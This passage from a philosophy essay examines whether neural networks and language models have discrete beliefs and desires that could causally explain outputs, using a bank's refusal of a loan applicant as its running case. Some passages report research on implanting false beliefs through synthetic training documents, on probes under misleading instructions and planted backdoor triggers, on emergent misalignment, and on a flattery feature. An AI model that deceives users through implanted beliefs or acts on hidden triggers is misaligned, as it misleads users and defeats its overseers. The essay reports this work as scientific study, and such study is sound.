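As Egan presents it, Ramsey and colleagues' argument starts from the premise that the network has no discrete parts that represent individual propositions. They conclude that no representation of a particular proposition plays a causal role in it. But according to folk psychology, particular beliefs do play causal roles, so if the best models of human cognition are networks of this sort, folk psychology is false. Egan objects that the first conclusion follows only if a representation has to be a discrete, identifiable part in order to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this. People who work on distributed representations generally treat them as causes.

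A case much smaller than Network A shows why the step is doubtful. Take a single output unit with two weights, and code one question, P, as (0.8, 0.6) and another, Q, as (0.6, −0.8). Let an output of 1 mean "true". With weights of 1.4 and −0.2, the unit gives the answer "true" to both questions:

P: 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1

Q: 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

If the weights are then changed to 0.8 and 0.6, the output for P is still 1, but the output for Q is 0. Both weights carried information about both questions, and both changed, but the network lost only one stored answer. So the scattered differences between Networks A and B don't show that Network B contains nothing separate for "Fish have eggs".

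The example works because the codes for P and Q are perpendicular. Network A has sixteen propositions to store but only four hidden units, so at most four directions in its hidden-unit space can be perpendicular to one another. Its storage may well be as tangled as Ramsey and colleagues describe, but another network with distributed storage might differ.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the same step. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, so is every other representation they encode. They offer as a counterexample what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

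A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that nothing causally discrete in such a network is truly distributed. In the two-weight example, the defender might say that P and Q each have a direction of their own, so the storage was local and only looked distributed. This saves the argument, but it changes "distributed" to mean roughly "impossible to separate", and nobody can tell whether a network is distributed in that sense from the fact that each weight serves many purposes.

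Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that networks might contain a hidden code that stores beliefs separately. The imagined critic compares this to a computer that scatters a sentence across many memory addresses, where someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such a code and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. That was reasonable in 1990. Researchers now search trained networks for such codes with simple classifiers and interventions, so the critic has a way to look for evidence.

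### Activation patterns and dispositions

If beliefs don't correspond to individual weights or units, they might correspond to patterns across units. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) held that the numbers in connectionist models stand for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. On this view, a concept or belief would have to be found in a pattern. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a comment on Smolensky's article, Stich warned that the success of such models might have much more radical consequences than Smolensky suggested.

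Several critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns are too brief to be beliefs, which last. A network has at most one pattern at a time, so its patterns can't be the thousands of beliefs a person has at once.

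This reply works against the claim that stored beliefs are activation patterns, but *active* beliefs could still be activation patterns. Egan sees no reason to demand the same account of both. She points out that models that store beliefs as sentence-like symbols also lack a uniform account, because they have too few symbols for everything a person believes and the rest have to be treated as dispositions. A network with one activation pattern at a time may also represent several contents at once. If a layer's activations are a weighted sum of many features, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, one pattern can carry several features at different strengths.

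Other critics, including Ned Block and Frank Jackson, suggested that a stored belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain input. Chalmers's proposal that stored attitudes are in the weights is similar. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such dispositions do last but can't act separately. Suppose a network accepts "The butler is lying" and would also accept "The hotel is closed" and "The train is out of service" if it received them. Nothing seems to settle whether either of these other dispositions played a part in its accepting the sentence about the butler.

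This seems to be their best reply, and it is convincing for Network A, which processes one proposition in a single pass and so has no chance to retrieve a fact about the train and then use it. But a language model writes a long answer one piece at a time, and a language-model agent goes through many steps. A pattern for "the train is out of service" might appear in one run and not in another. Using that information would then be different from merely storing it, although someone would still have to show that the pattern affected the answer.

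Andy Clark tried to do without separate states altogether. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* discusses a version of his account in which a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without the belief. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, she would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash, unlike her belief about cats, was a cause of the call, however much their representations overlap in her head.

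Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered about the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test gives the wrong result, as the similar test did for Mary and her asparagus. The test is also hard to apply to a network. To find out what would have happened without one belief, we need a version of the network that lacks this belief and is otherwise the same, but retraining Network A without "Dogs have fur" would change weights throughout. Clark hoped to say which beliefs are causes without assuming that beliefs are discrete, but his test needs a way to remove one belief and keep the rest.

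### Beliefs as higher-level descriptions

Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, argues that the step from networks to eliminativism depends on a shallow view of explanation. A good high-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite different, and talk of beliefs may do this even if it picks out no discrete state in any individual's processing. This answers the complaint about kinds, because all the networks that store the fact about dogs' fur could have something important in common at the level of beliefs, even if what they share can't be described in terms of weights and biases.

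In Egan's example, molecular geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anaemia. The gene plays a distinct part in the development of the condition. Its chemical structure is probably not a significant unit in biochemistry, but no one infers from this that the gene is not a cause. Similarly, a belief could be discrete and active at the level of psychology even if a theorist studying the network sees only numbers spread across it.

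Davidson would have expected representations to be distributed, since under his anomalous monism beliefs are causes even though no strict laws connect them with physical kinds of state.

According to Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Clark thought that connectionists find these higher-level descriptions by training a network first and looking for principles afterwards, whereas the older practice was to work out the principles of a task before building a system to perform it. Connectionists deliberately damage or alter the network to see what happens, which Clark called "network pathology", or they run a cluster analysis to see which inputs produce similar patterns of activation. Zerilli thinks a large family of current methods for explaining AI systems works this way. If Clark is right about the method, nobody can settle whether a network has belief-like states by pointing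 to its design.

The gene is a better model for the causal account than grouping is. We could group the bank's model with all the other systems that "believe" missed payments are a bad sign, because they respond to missed payments in similar ways, but we still wouldn't know whether this belief or something about Ruth's postcode caused her refusal. Geneticists can tell which of two genes caused a condition. A description of a network in terms of beliefs would have to let us do the same with beliefs and desires before it could distinguish Alice's active desire from her idle one.

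### Beliefs that are not inner states at all

A bolder reply accepts everything that Ramsey and colleagues say about networks. In van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*|

One response is that if networks contain no discrete beliefs, this is evidence that beliefs were never discrete inner states, which is a much less paradoxical conclusion than that nobody believes anything. Gilbert Ryle held that to believe something is to tend to act in a wide variety of ways that fit together. His student Daniel Dennett treats beliefs as abstract states that we attribute to a whole system in order to predict it. Both can agree that complicated machinery causes the behaviour, but they deny that beliefs are parts of that machinery.

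Van Gelder accepts that if some mental states are not inner causes, the mind is more than the inner processing that cognitive scientists study, much as an economy is more than its factories.

The reply defends the existence of beliefs, but it doesn't obviously help Davidson. If the model's belief that Ruth will default is a pattern in its behaviour, it is hard to see how that belief could have caused the model to refuse her, since the refusal is an instance of that behaviour. Egan's position is more useful to a causalist. She agrees that folk psychology describes the inner causes of behaviour, but argues that it doesn't require a brain or a network to realise them in any particular way.

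Stich later came to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument. Moving from "folk psychology makes many false claims about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, even modest errors in the theory would mean that those things don't exist. If a word can refer to things very unlike their descriptions, as William Lycan thinks "belief" might, then perhaps phlogiston exists and is oxygen. The 1990 paper had placed the correct theory somewhere between these two. Stich now thought that no theory of reference was correct for such cases, and that eliminativism was probably neither true nor false. His doubts don't affect the earlier part of the argument, about whether one belief rather than another can be the cause.

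### The premises applied to language models

That earlier part is enough to threaten a causal reason explanation of an AI output. Suppose that such explanations assume propositional modularity, and that the bank's model has no states that can act separately. Then there is no answer to whether the model refused Ruth because it believed she had missed payments or because it believed she was new in her job, so Davidson's causal condition can't be satisfied, whether or not we also conclude that beliefs don't exist.

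The premise about propositional modularity concerns our ordinary concept of belief, and no experiment on a network would test it. The premise that human memory works like Network A is an empirical claim about people. The argument doesn't need it when applied to an AI system, because the network is then the system we want to explain, not a model of something else. The remaining premise is that a particular trained network has no separable states with propositional contents. This is also an empirical claim, and what is true of a network with 73 adjustable numbers may not be true of a large language model.

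*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises a more recent version of the worry. It contrasts the continuous vectors that language models process with discrete propositional units. According to the paper, there is a basic mismatch between such models and philosophies that start from the proposition. But continuity alone doesn't show that a model lacks separate beliefs. The voltages in a computer's circuits also vary continuously, and the computer can still store separate sentences. The two-weight unit likewise used continuous numbers and kept P and Q separate.

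The paper mentions Chalmers's project of interpreting AI systems through their propositional attitudes as a contrast. Chalmers would extend his broader class of attitudes to states whose contents are not structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places. This would revise the everyday categories but still allow that beliefs exist, just as astronomers rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets without concluding, as people did about witches, that there were none. But maps make it harder to treat beliefs as discrete. Moving one town on a map changes its distance from every other town, so someone who corrects a mental map changes many beliefs at once. An explanation might then have to cite the whole map.

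Language-model agents offer a different way to get separate beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents meet the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for having beliefs and desires.

Fodor held that thinking uses an inner code of sentence-like symbols, a "language of thought", and *AI Wellbeing* claims that the agents' language of thought is English. The paper concedes that philosophers who tie belief to the internal organisation psychologists find in human beings will disagree, because the agents are organised so differently.

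Suppose the bank's agent keeps its notes on Ruth in a text file. One line records that she missed two payments and another that she started a new job in March. Either could support a refusal, so the agent is in Alice's position. The lines are discrete, and a clerk could delete one without changing the other. But the language model that reads the file is a neural network that takes in both lines together, so they may not have separate effects inside it. The network may also have learned in training that people in new jobs default more often, although no line in the file records this.

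## Finding beliefs inside trained networks

The agent's notes list the two facts about Ruth on separate lines, but a language model has to read them, and it is unclear what happens to the facts inside the model. Researchers can record every activation while the model reads the notes, change any activation, and run the model again. It is harder to say which of their findings would count as a belief.

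A method for finding beliefs has to identify the propositions a model represents, not just the concepts, and then the model's attitude to those propositions. Chalmers's "kill humans" example shows that finding active concepts is not enough. Finding the right proposition is not enough either, because the model might only be supposing it, or keeping track of what the credit bureau reported without accepting it.

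### Logs of thoughts and reasons

Chalmers's long-term goal for this research is *thought logging*, which means listing a system's propositional attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. The first two entries are close to a primary reason in Davidson's sense, since they give something the program favours and a judgement that the move will bring it about. No log could list everything a system believes, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones.

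Such a log could still leave out the system's reasons. Suppose the agent's log shows a judgement that Ruth missed two payments, a judgement that she is new in her job, and then the refusal. We still couldn't tell which judgement, if either, was the agent's reason, just as we couldn't tell why Alice went to her office. Chalmers suggests extending the log with *reason logging*, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. These links would show which judgements played such a role in the refusal. But they would record only causation, and an attitude can cause something without being the reason for it, as the climber's wish to be rid of the weight did. A reason log would need some further test of whether the earlier attitude *supports* the later one.

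Philosophers asked in the 1970s what someone would need to know to draw up such a list for a person. In Davidson's version, which he called *radical interpretation*, the interpreter must work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, including speech. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about an imaginary subject called Karl, including what goes on in his brain, and must work out the rest. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, but it nearly is one for an artificial network, because researchers can know almost everything about the network's computation.

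Davidson and Lewis would interpret the same experiment differently. Suppose a pattern of activations suggests that a model believes something, but nearly everything the model does suggests that it doesn't. Davidson's interpreter would have no reason to change a conclusion based on the model's behavior, while Lewis's would have to weigh the behavior and the activations together.

### What makes a state stand for something

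Two tests of what an inner state represents recur in philosophical theories of content and in laboratory practice. The information test considers what the state correlates with. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present. The use test considers what effects the state has. If strengthening a pattern of activity makes a model talk about cats, this is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

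Either test can mislead on its own. Ruth's postcode may correlate with her ethnicity, so researchers might be able to read her ethnicity from the activations of the bank's model even if no later step in the calculation depends on that information. Strengthening some other pattern might always raise the predicted chance of default, but the pattern could stand for missed payments, shortage of money, or carelessness in general, and its use alone may not show which. Chalmers reports that theories of content increasingly appeal to both information and use.

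Externalists add that the content of a state depends partly on facts outside the system. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there could have the same inner workings as a person on Earth, but her thoughts about "water" would be about the other liquid. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage as a result. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but these don't answer her question. With other training data, the same initial program could have learned to predict people's favourite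 films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the score is about credit risk because of the system's causal history. They think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, so they propose more abstract versions that machines could satisfy.

This would answer Lucie's question about the final score. But she also asks which other meaningful states led to it, and points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483. The bank replies that no single point in the network means anything, which is close to what Ramsey and colleagues concluded about Network A. Even if the bank were right, a training history might give the score a content, but a reason explanation also needs meaningful states that led to the score.

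Externalism also makes it harder to find beliefs by looking inside a network, since two networks with the same weights could represent different things. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can often use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which leave out the part of the content that depends on the environment. Most explanations of a loan decision would lose little from this omission.

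### Editing a stored fact

Some earlier research looked for stored facts through their effects. In causal tracing, researchers give a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". They then corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gives that answer, and restore the original activations in one place at a time. The places where this brings back "Paris" matter most to the answer. In experiments from 2022, these places included a middle layer. When the researchers changed the weights there so that the model answered "Rome", it also began to advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

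The edit looks like it replaces one belief with another, but the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". The method also seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, as it treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Chalmers concludes that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the proposition. It relies almost entirely on the use test, and on a narrow range of uses.

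Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested editing much more widely. They tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A current editing method did badly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others.

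Another method worked much better. The researchers wrote a long description of a world in which the false fact was true, had a language model generate articles, textbooks and other documents set in that world, and trained the model on 40,000 of them along with as many ordinary web texts. The resulting models usually applied the false fact in distantly related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. The method worked less well for false facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls similar cases in humans "in-between believing", and Chalmers suggests treating a model's unstable verdicts in the same way.

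These results bear on whether stored beliefs are discrete. The successful method implanted a fact along with its background and consequences, which fits Egan's point that people gain and lose beliefs in clusters. It also let training change any of the weights, and it did better than the method that targeted particular places in the network. So a model can acquire something that works like a new belief without anyone knowing where it is, or whether it is in any one place.

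### Reading propositions from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Many probes detect only concepts. For example, to find out whether a layer represents cats, researchers train a probe to distinguish the layer's activations for pictures of cats from its activations for other pictures.

Probes can also detect propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the board from its activations, including whether there was a black tile on the square e4. The probes succeeded, which shows that the activations carry this information. The researchers then altered the activations to correspond to a white tile on e4, and the network chose moves that suited a white tile there better than a black one. The state passed both tests, and its content was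 a proposition that could be true or false.

Beliefs are easy to find in a network trained on Othello because researchers know the state of every square and can train a probe for each one. They can't train a probe for everything a language model might think, so they need to build propositions out of concepts, as sentences are built out of words. But a list of active concepts doesn't determine how they combine. The same four concepts are active whether Greg is a nurse and Laura a physicist or the other way round.

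Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a mechanism that keeps such pairs apart. The model adds matching vectors, which act as labels, to the activations for an entity and its attribute. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" get one matching pair of labels, and "blue" and "circle" get another. They observed this in every sufficiently large model from two families, Pythia and LLaMA. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the labels to recover whole propositions. One set of probes picks out names, another picks out occupations, and a further step compares their labels to produce propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They trained the probes on simple English templates, but the method also worked on short stories and Spanish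 translations.

It recovers a proposition, though not clearly a belief. A model that processes a detective novel has to keep track of who is a detective, but that doesn't mean it believes the novel is true.

Feng and colleagues also examined cases where the model's answers were unfaithful to the text because the input contained misleading instructions, an attacker had planted a hidden trigger, or the model showed gender bias. In all three cases, the propositions they decoded still matched the text, but something else decided the answer. This resembles the officer's grudge, which she had but did not act on. It is some evidence that a network can have a state that plays no part in producing a particular output, which Ramsey and colleagues doubted. So finding "Ruth missed two payments" in the agent's activations would not show that this was why it refused her.

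The method can find only the kinds of entity and attribute that researchers decide in advance to look for. A model also may not store the state of a situation in any one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes on a large Llama model that reads about objects in seven boxes and operations that change their contents. At the last word, the model's activations did not consistently encode what was in all the boxes. The information may be spread over earlier words, for the model to retrieve when a question requires it. If so, a thought log taken at a single point would miss much of what the model could use.

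### Features nobody asked for

Probes find only what researchers train them to find. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can look for features they haven't specified in advance. It is a small network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations using a middle layer in which only a few units may be active at a time. In terms of the weighted sum given earlier, it is meant to estimate the directions φ and the strengths f(x). Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each unit and try to interpret it.

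In 2024 Anthropic, an AI company, applied the method to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units. According to Chalmers, just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model constantly brought up the bridge. Just over half of London's boroughs had their own units.

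Most of these units seem to stand for concepts. A few, such as the unit for unsafe code, may stand for something closer to a proposition. Others may not represent anything to the model. One unit is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers points out that someone can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery. There are far too many propositions for each to have its own unit, so he suggests combining autoencoders with a method for finding which concepts are bound together. An autoencoder could then supply a less restricted vocabulary than probes for names and occupations. But he knows of no published result that shows how to read attitudes this way. A log of active features for Ruth's case might include *missed payment* and *default*, but it would not show whether the model had judged that she would default or had only considered it.

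### Standards for a belief

Researchers who want to find out whether a language model accepts a sentence, as well as how it represents the sentence's content, have mostly looked for a general marker of truth. They give the model many true and false sentences and train a probe to distinguish the two groups by their activations. If the activations encode acceptance consistently, the probe may also detect whether the model accepts other sentences.

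Some critics think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided, because training only teaches these models to predict the next word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do that. It might also help a model predict text. They recommend looking inside a language model because its behaviour gives an interpreter so little evidence of what it believes. We can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, for example, but this doesn't work for a language model, which can't collect winnings. They also mention that language models don't plan for the long term, though this is less true of today's agents than of the models of 2024.

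Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal representation of truth. All four come in degrees.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for sentences that mean the same, and it extends to sentences built with "not", "and" and "or".
- *Uniformity*: it takes the same form across subjects, so that researchers can read beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in one way.
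- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to output.

Truth probes are accurate, but accuracy on its own is weak evidence that they detect truth. Test sentences have to be uncontroversial, and in such sentences truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most people in the West. In earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein, some probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but their training sentences did not include negations. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

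Suppose, for example, that a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 if the things a sentence mentions usually go together, like Paris and France, and −1 if they don't. The second is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 1), and "Paris is in Spain" gives (−1, −1). The two numbers always agree in sentences without "not", so a probe trained only on those may well learn to add them. But "Paris is not in France" gives (1, −1) and "Paris is not in Spain" gives (−1, 1). Both sum to 0, so the probe can't separate the true sentence from the false one, even though the second number does.

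Now suppose the model marks truth more strongly, with 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. A probe that weights each number in proportion to the difference between its values for true and false training sentences will multiply the first number by 1 and the second by 3. "Paris is not in France" now gets 1 − 9 = −8, and "Paris is not in Spain" gets −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe classifies both correctly. Whether a probe handles negation correctly may therefore depend as much on the model as on the probe.

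In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. With Llama-2-7B, an older and smaller model, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. To check that the probes were not creating the pattern themselves, the researchers replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, and the probes then did little better than chance.

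This is progress on coherence, though the threshold for success was low. A probe passed if it was more likely than not to score a random true statement above a random false one. A model with coherent beliefs that accepts that Paris is in France should also reject the claim that Paris is not in France, but a probe could pass even if the model accepted many such contradictory pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", but they did worse with "or" on three of the topics.

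The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative sentences about cities, which they call weak evidence against uniformity. Bao and colleagues later found that probes trained on plain statements also worked on questions and answers. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that ensures a representation is useful to *us*. A model might represent truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs, but researchers would have no systematic way to read them. A causalist who only wants to know whether the model has beliefs could drop this requirement.

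The causal account depends most on use. In one experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers asked a model whether a statement was true and altered its activations along the supposed truth direction. If such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, this is evidence that it was using the representation. But this experiment tested only reports of truth, and beliefs also guide people when nobody has asked for a report. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers reverse its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should stop recommending an umbrella. They say nobody has tested this comprehensively across different tasks, because nobody understands well enough how a language model decides what to output.

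### When speech, conduct and probes disagree

Models may not believe everything they say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play fifteen historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have accepted the false claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The researchers measured how far role-playing moved such claims on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

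A Llama model trained on 300 examples of questions answered in character adopted the character almost perfectly, but the false claims rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them against a challenge 14 per cent of the time. *Emergent misalignment* is a condition in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In a model with this condition, the most affected claims were about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them, and these rose by 0.28. The misaligned model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time.

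So far the probe and the conduct agree, and they support a distinction between playing a part and holding a view. But a third method, which trained the model more deeply on a written description of each character, raised the probe reading by only 0.12, yet the model defended its false claims 62 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two models had different claims to defend. If the probe measures belief, the model defended many claims that it only slightly believed. The alternative is that conduct shows belief and the probe missed most of the change. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for both kinds of evidence, and acknowledge that their probes may be tracking something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

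Slocum and colleagues ran into the same problem. Standard truth probes classified most of their implanted falsehoods as true. The probes did so even when the researchers had only told the model the false fact in a persuasive prompt, although models prompted this way often gave up the claim under pressure. The researchers then designed a stricter test, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated the false facts from the true ones. This test detected most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date.

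Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the facts that the test detected. When they analysed such a probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how "normal" a text is. The documents they had used to implant the false facts contained unusually many words for surprise. The direction a probe finds can separate true statements from false ones without being the model's representation of truth.

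### Belief, and one belief among others

Whether these findings satisfy the belief condition depends on how much belief requires. Chalmers's broad notion of a "model" of the world requires only an inner state that has content and guides what the system does. The Othello network has such states. Larger language models probably do too, at least for simple facts, since they represent who does what in a text and distinguish true sentences from false ones fairly consistently. Davidson requires a large and mostly coherent body of attitudes, and both the Othello network and the bank's classifier fall far short of this. The Othello network may represent a black tile on e4, but it has no other beliefs about tiles, or about anything outside the game. The classifier may give Ruth a 0.81 chance of default, but it can't represent "Ruth will default or her brother will repay her debts", so Herrmann and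 Levinstein's standard of coherence hardly applies to it. Language models are much better candidates, and the results on negation suggest that larger ones are better than smaller ones.

The causal account also requires one belief to be able to affect an output while others don't. The strongest evidence for this comes from the Othello network, the less promising candidate for having beliefs. When researchers changed its representation of one square, its moves changed to match. Truth probes are less specific, because they detect a feature that thousands of sentences share, when someone presents one of those sentences to the model. Using a probe to show that the bank's agent accepts the sentence "People who miss payments often default" is like asking the loan officer whether she agrees with it. Her agreement wouldn't show that she had it in mind on Tuesday at ten, or that she acted on it. Propositional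 probes come closer, because they read particular facts from the activations while the model is working, but they don't distinguish accepting a fact from keeping track of what a text says.

These findings don't support the general claim that a network with distributed storage can't have separate states with propositional contents. The Othello results are a counterexample for active states, and the binding results suggest that language models also keep some of their active contents separate. Separate stored beliefs remain doubtful, because attempts to edit them one at a time have mostly failed. In Ruth's case, an investigator would have to find the proposition that she missed two payments in the agent's activations, show that the agent accepted it, and change it without changing what the agent represents about her job. If the decision then changed, the agent's representation of the missed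 payments could plausibly count as the belief half of a reason.

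## Whether models have desires that explain their outputs

A belief about Ruth's missed payments would not by itself explain why the bank refused her. Suppose the bank's classifier gives her a 0.81 chance of default. A cautious bank refuses her at that score, while a lender that makes its money from late fees might approve her because of the same prediction. The lenders want different things, and they, rather than the classifier, decide which scores lead to a refusal. Zerilli considers a classifier's desires trivial, but language models and agents do more than return a score. On the causal account, one of these systems refused Ruth for a reason only if the system itself favoured some outcome.

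### How a desire differs from a belief

Anscombe illustrated direction of fit with a shopping list. A man fills his basket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may match word for word. But if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should change the word on his list, while the shopper can't correct his mistake that way.

Researchers can't tell which list a pattern of activations resembles just by looking at it. Michael Smith's version of the distinction is easier to test because it concerns what the states do. A belief that P tends to disappear when a person perceives that P is false, whereas a desire that P tends to survive and to dispose her to bring P about. Suppose researchers find a state in the bank's agent with the content "Ruth's file is complete", and they remove a bank statement from the file. The state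 was working like a belief if it fades, and like a desire if it persists and the agent goes looking for the statement.

The agent should also change its methods when circumstances change. If the credit bureau's website is down, an agent that wants a complete file will try another source, and it will stop once it has what it needs. What it does should depend on its beliefs too. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Robert Stalnaker's version of the standard theory of desire, on which a desire disposes an agent to do what would satisfy it if the agent's beliefs were true. An agent that wants Ruth to receive a letter, and wrongly believes that she still lives at her old address, will post it there. To identify a desire, an experimenter therefore has to vary the system's beliefs as well as its actual circumstances.

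Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition of this sort is enough. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Knowing about this state lets us predict what he will do, but it doesn't show us what appealed to him about doing it, which Davidson thought a reason should show. (Davidson also counted sudden urges as pro-attitudes, so he might have counted Quinn's state as one too.) On the hedonic theory of desire, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so, and a machine without conscious experience would therefore have no desires. The standard theory has no such requirement, and it is the only one of these theories that behavioural experiments could show a model to satisfy.

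### Four things people call a model's goal

When people talk about a model's goal, they may mean

- the *training objective*, such as reducing the error in predicted defaults,
- the *instruction* in the prompt, such as "Refuse applicants who are likely to default",
- an *inferred preference*, which an observer works out from the model's choices, or
- an *internal goal state*, which makes the system choose and revise its steps toward an outcome.

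The training objective can't be the desire in a reason explanation of why the model refused Ruth's request. Engineers applied the objective before she made the request, and the finished network need not contain anything that favours what the objective rewarded.

An instruction is a better candidate for the desire, because it is present when the model answers and a different instruction would often produce a different answer. But it expresses what the bank wants. If a manager tells the loan officer to refuse risky applicants, she learns what he wants, and she acts on that belief because she wants to do her job. An officer without that desire might ignore him. In a language model, the officer's desire would correspond to a tendency to follow instructions, which the developers' further training may have produced.

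A preference inferred from a model's choices summarises those choices but doesn't cause them, though it can be evidence for a state that does. Only an internal goal state could be a desire in Davidson's sense, because on his account a desire must combine with a belief to produce the output. Such a state might persist in the weights, or an instruction might create it for a single task.

### Asking models what they want to do

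One way to look for desires is to ask a model how much it wants to do something and then see what it does. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried this with five models, none of them recent, including GPT-4o and a small Llama. Their 264 tasks, divided into 1,305 subtasks, ranged from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. Before each subtask, the model rated its motivation from 0 to 100.

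The ratings were systematic. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, and the category of task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation. The models did not claim to be keen on every task, although one might expect that of systems trained to be helpful.

In separate sessions, the researchers offered each model 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average, and when it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly. But the researchers stopped the model as soon as it announced its choice, before it could start the task. The experiment therefore compares ratings with announced choices, and does not show whether a model would keep working at the task it chose or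 find a way round an obstacle, as it should if it wanted to do the task.

The models carried out the tasks in separate sessions, and another language model judged the results. Motivation ratings correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how the researchers asked for them, and so accounted for about 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance. Nahum and colleagues note that human studies find effects of similar size. However, ability could explain the correlation more simply than desire. When the models explained their low ratings, they mentioned being unable to do the task as well as finding it tedious, and a model that can't finish counting to a billion will score poorly on that task with or without a desire to do it.

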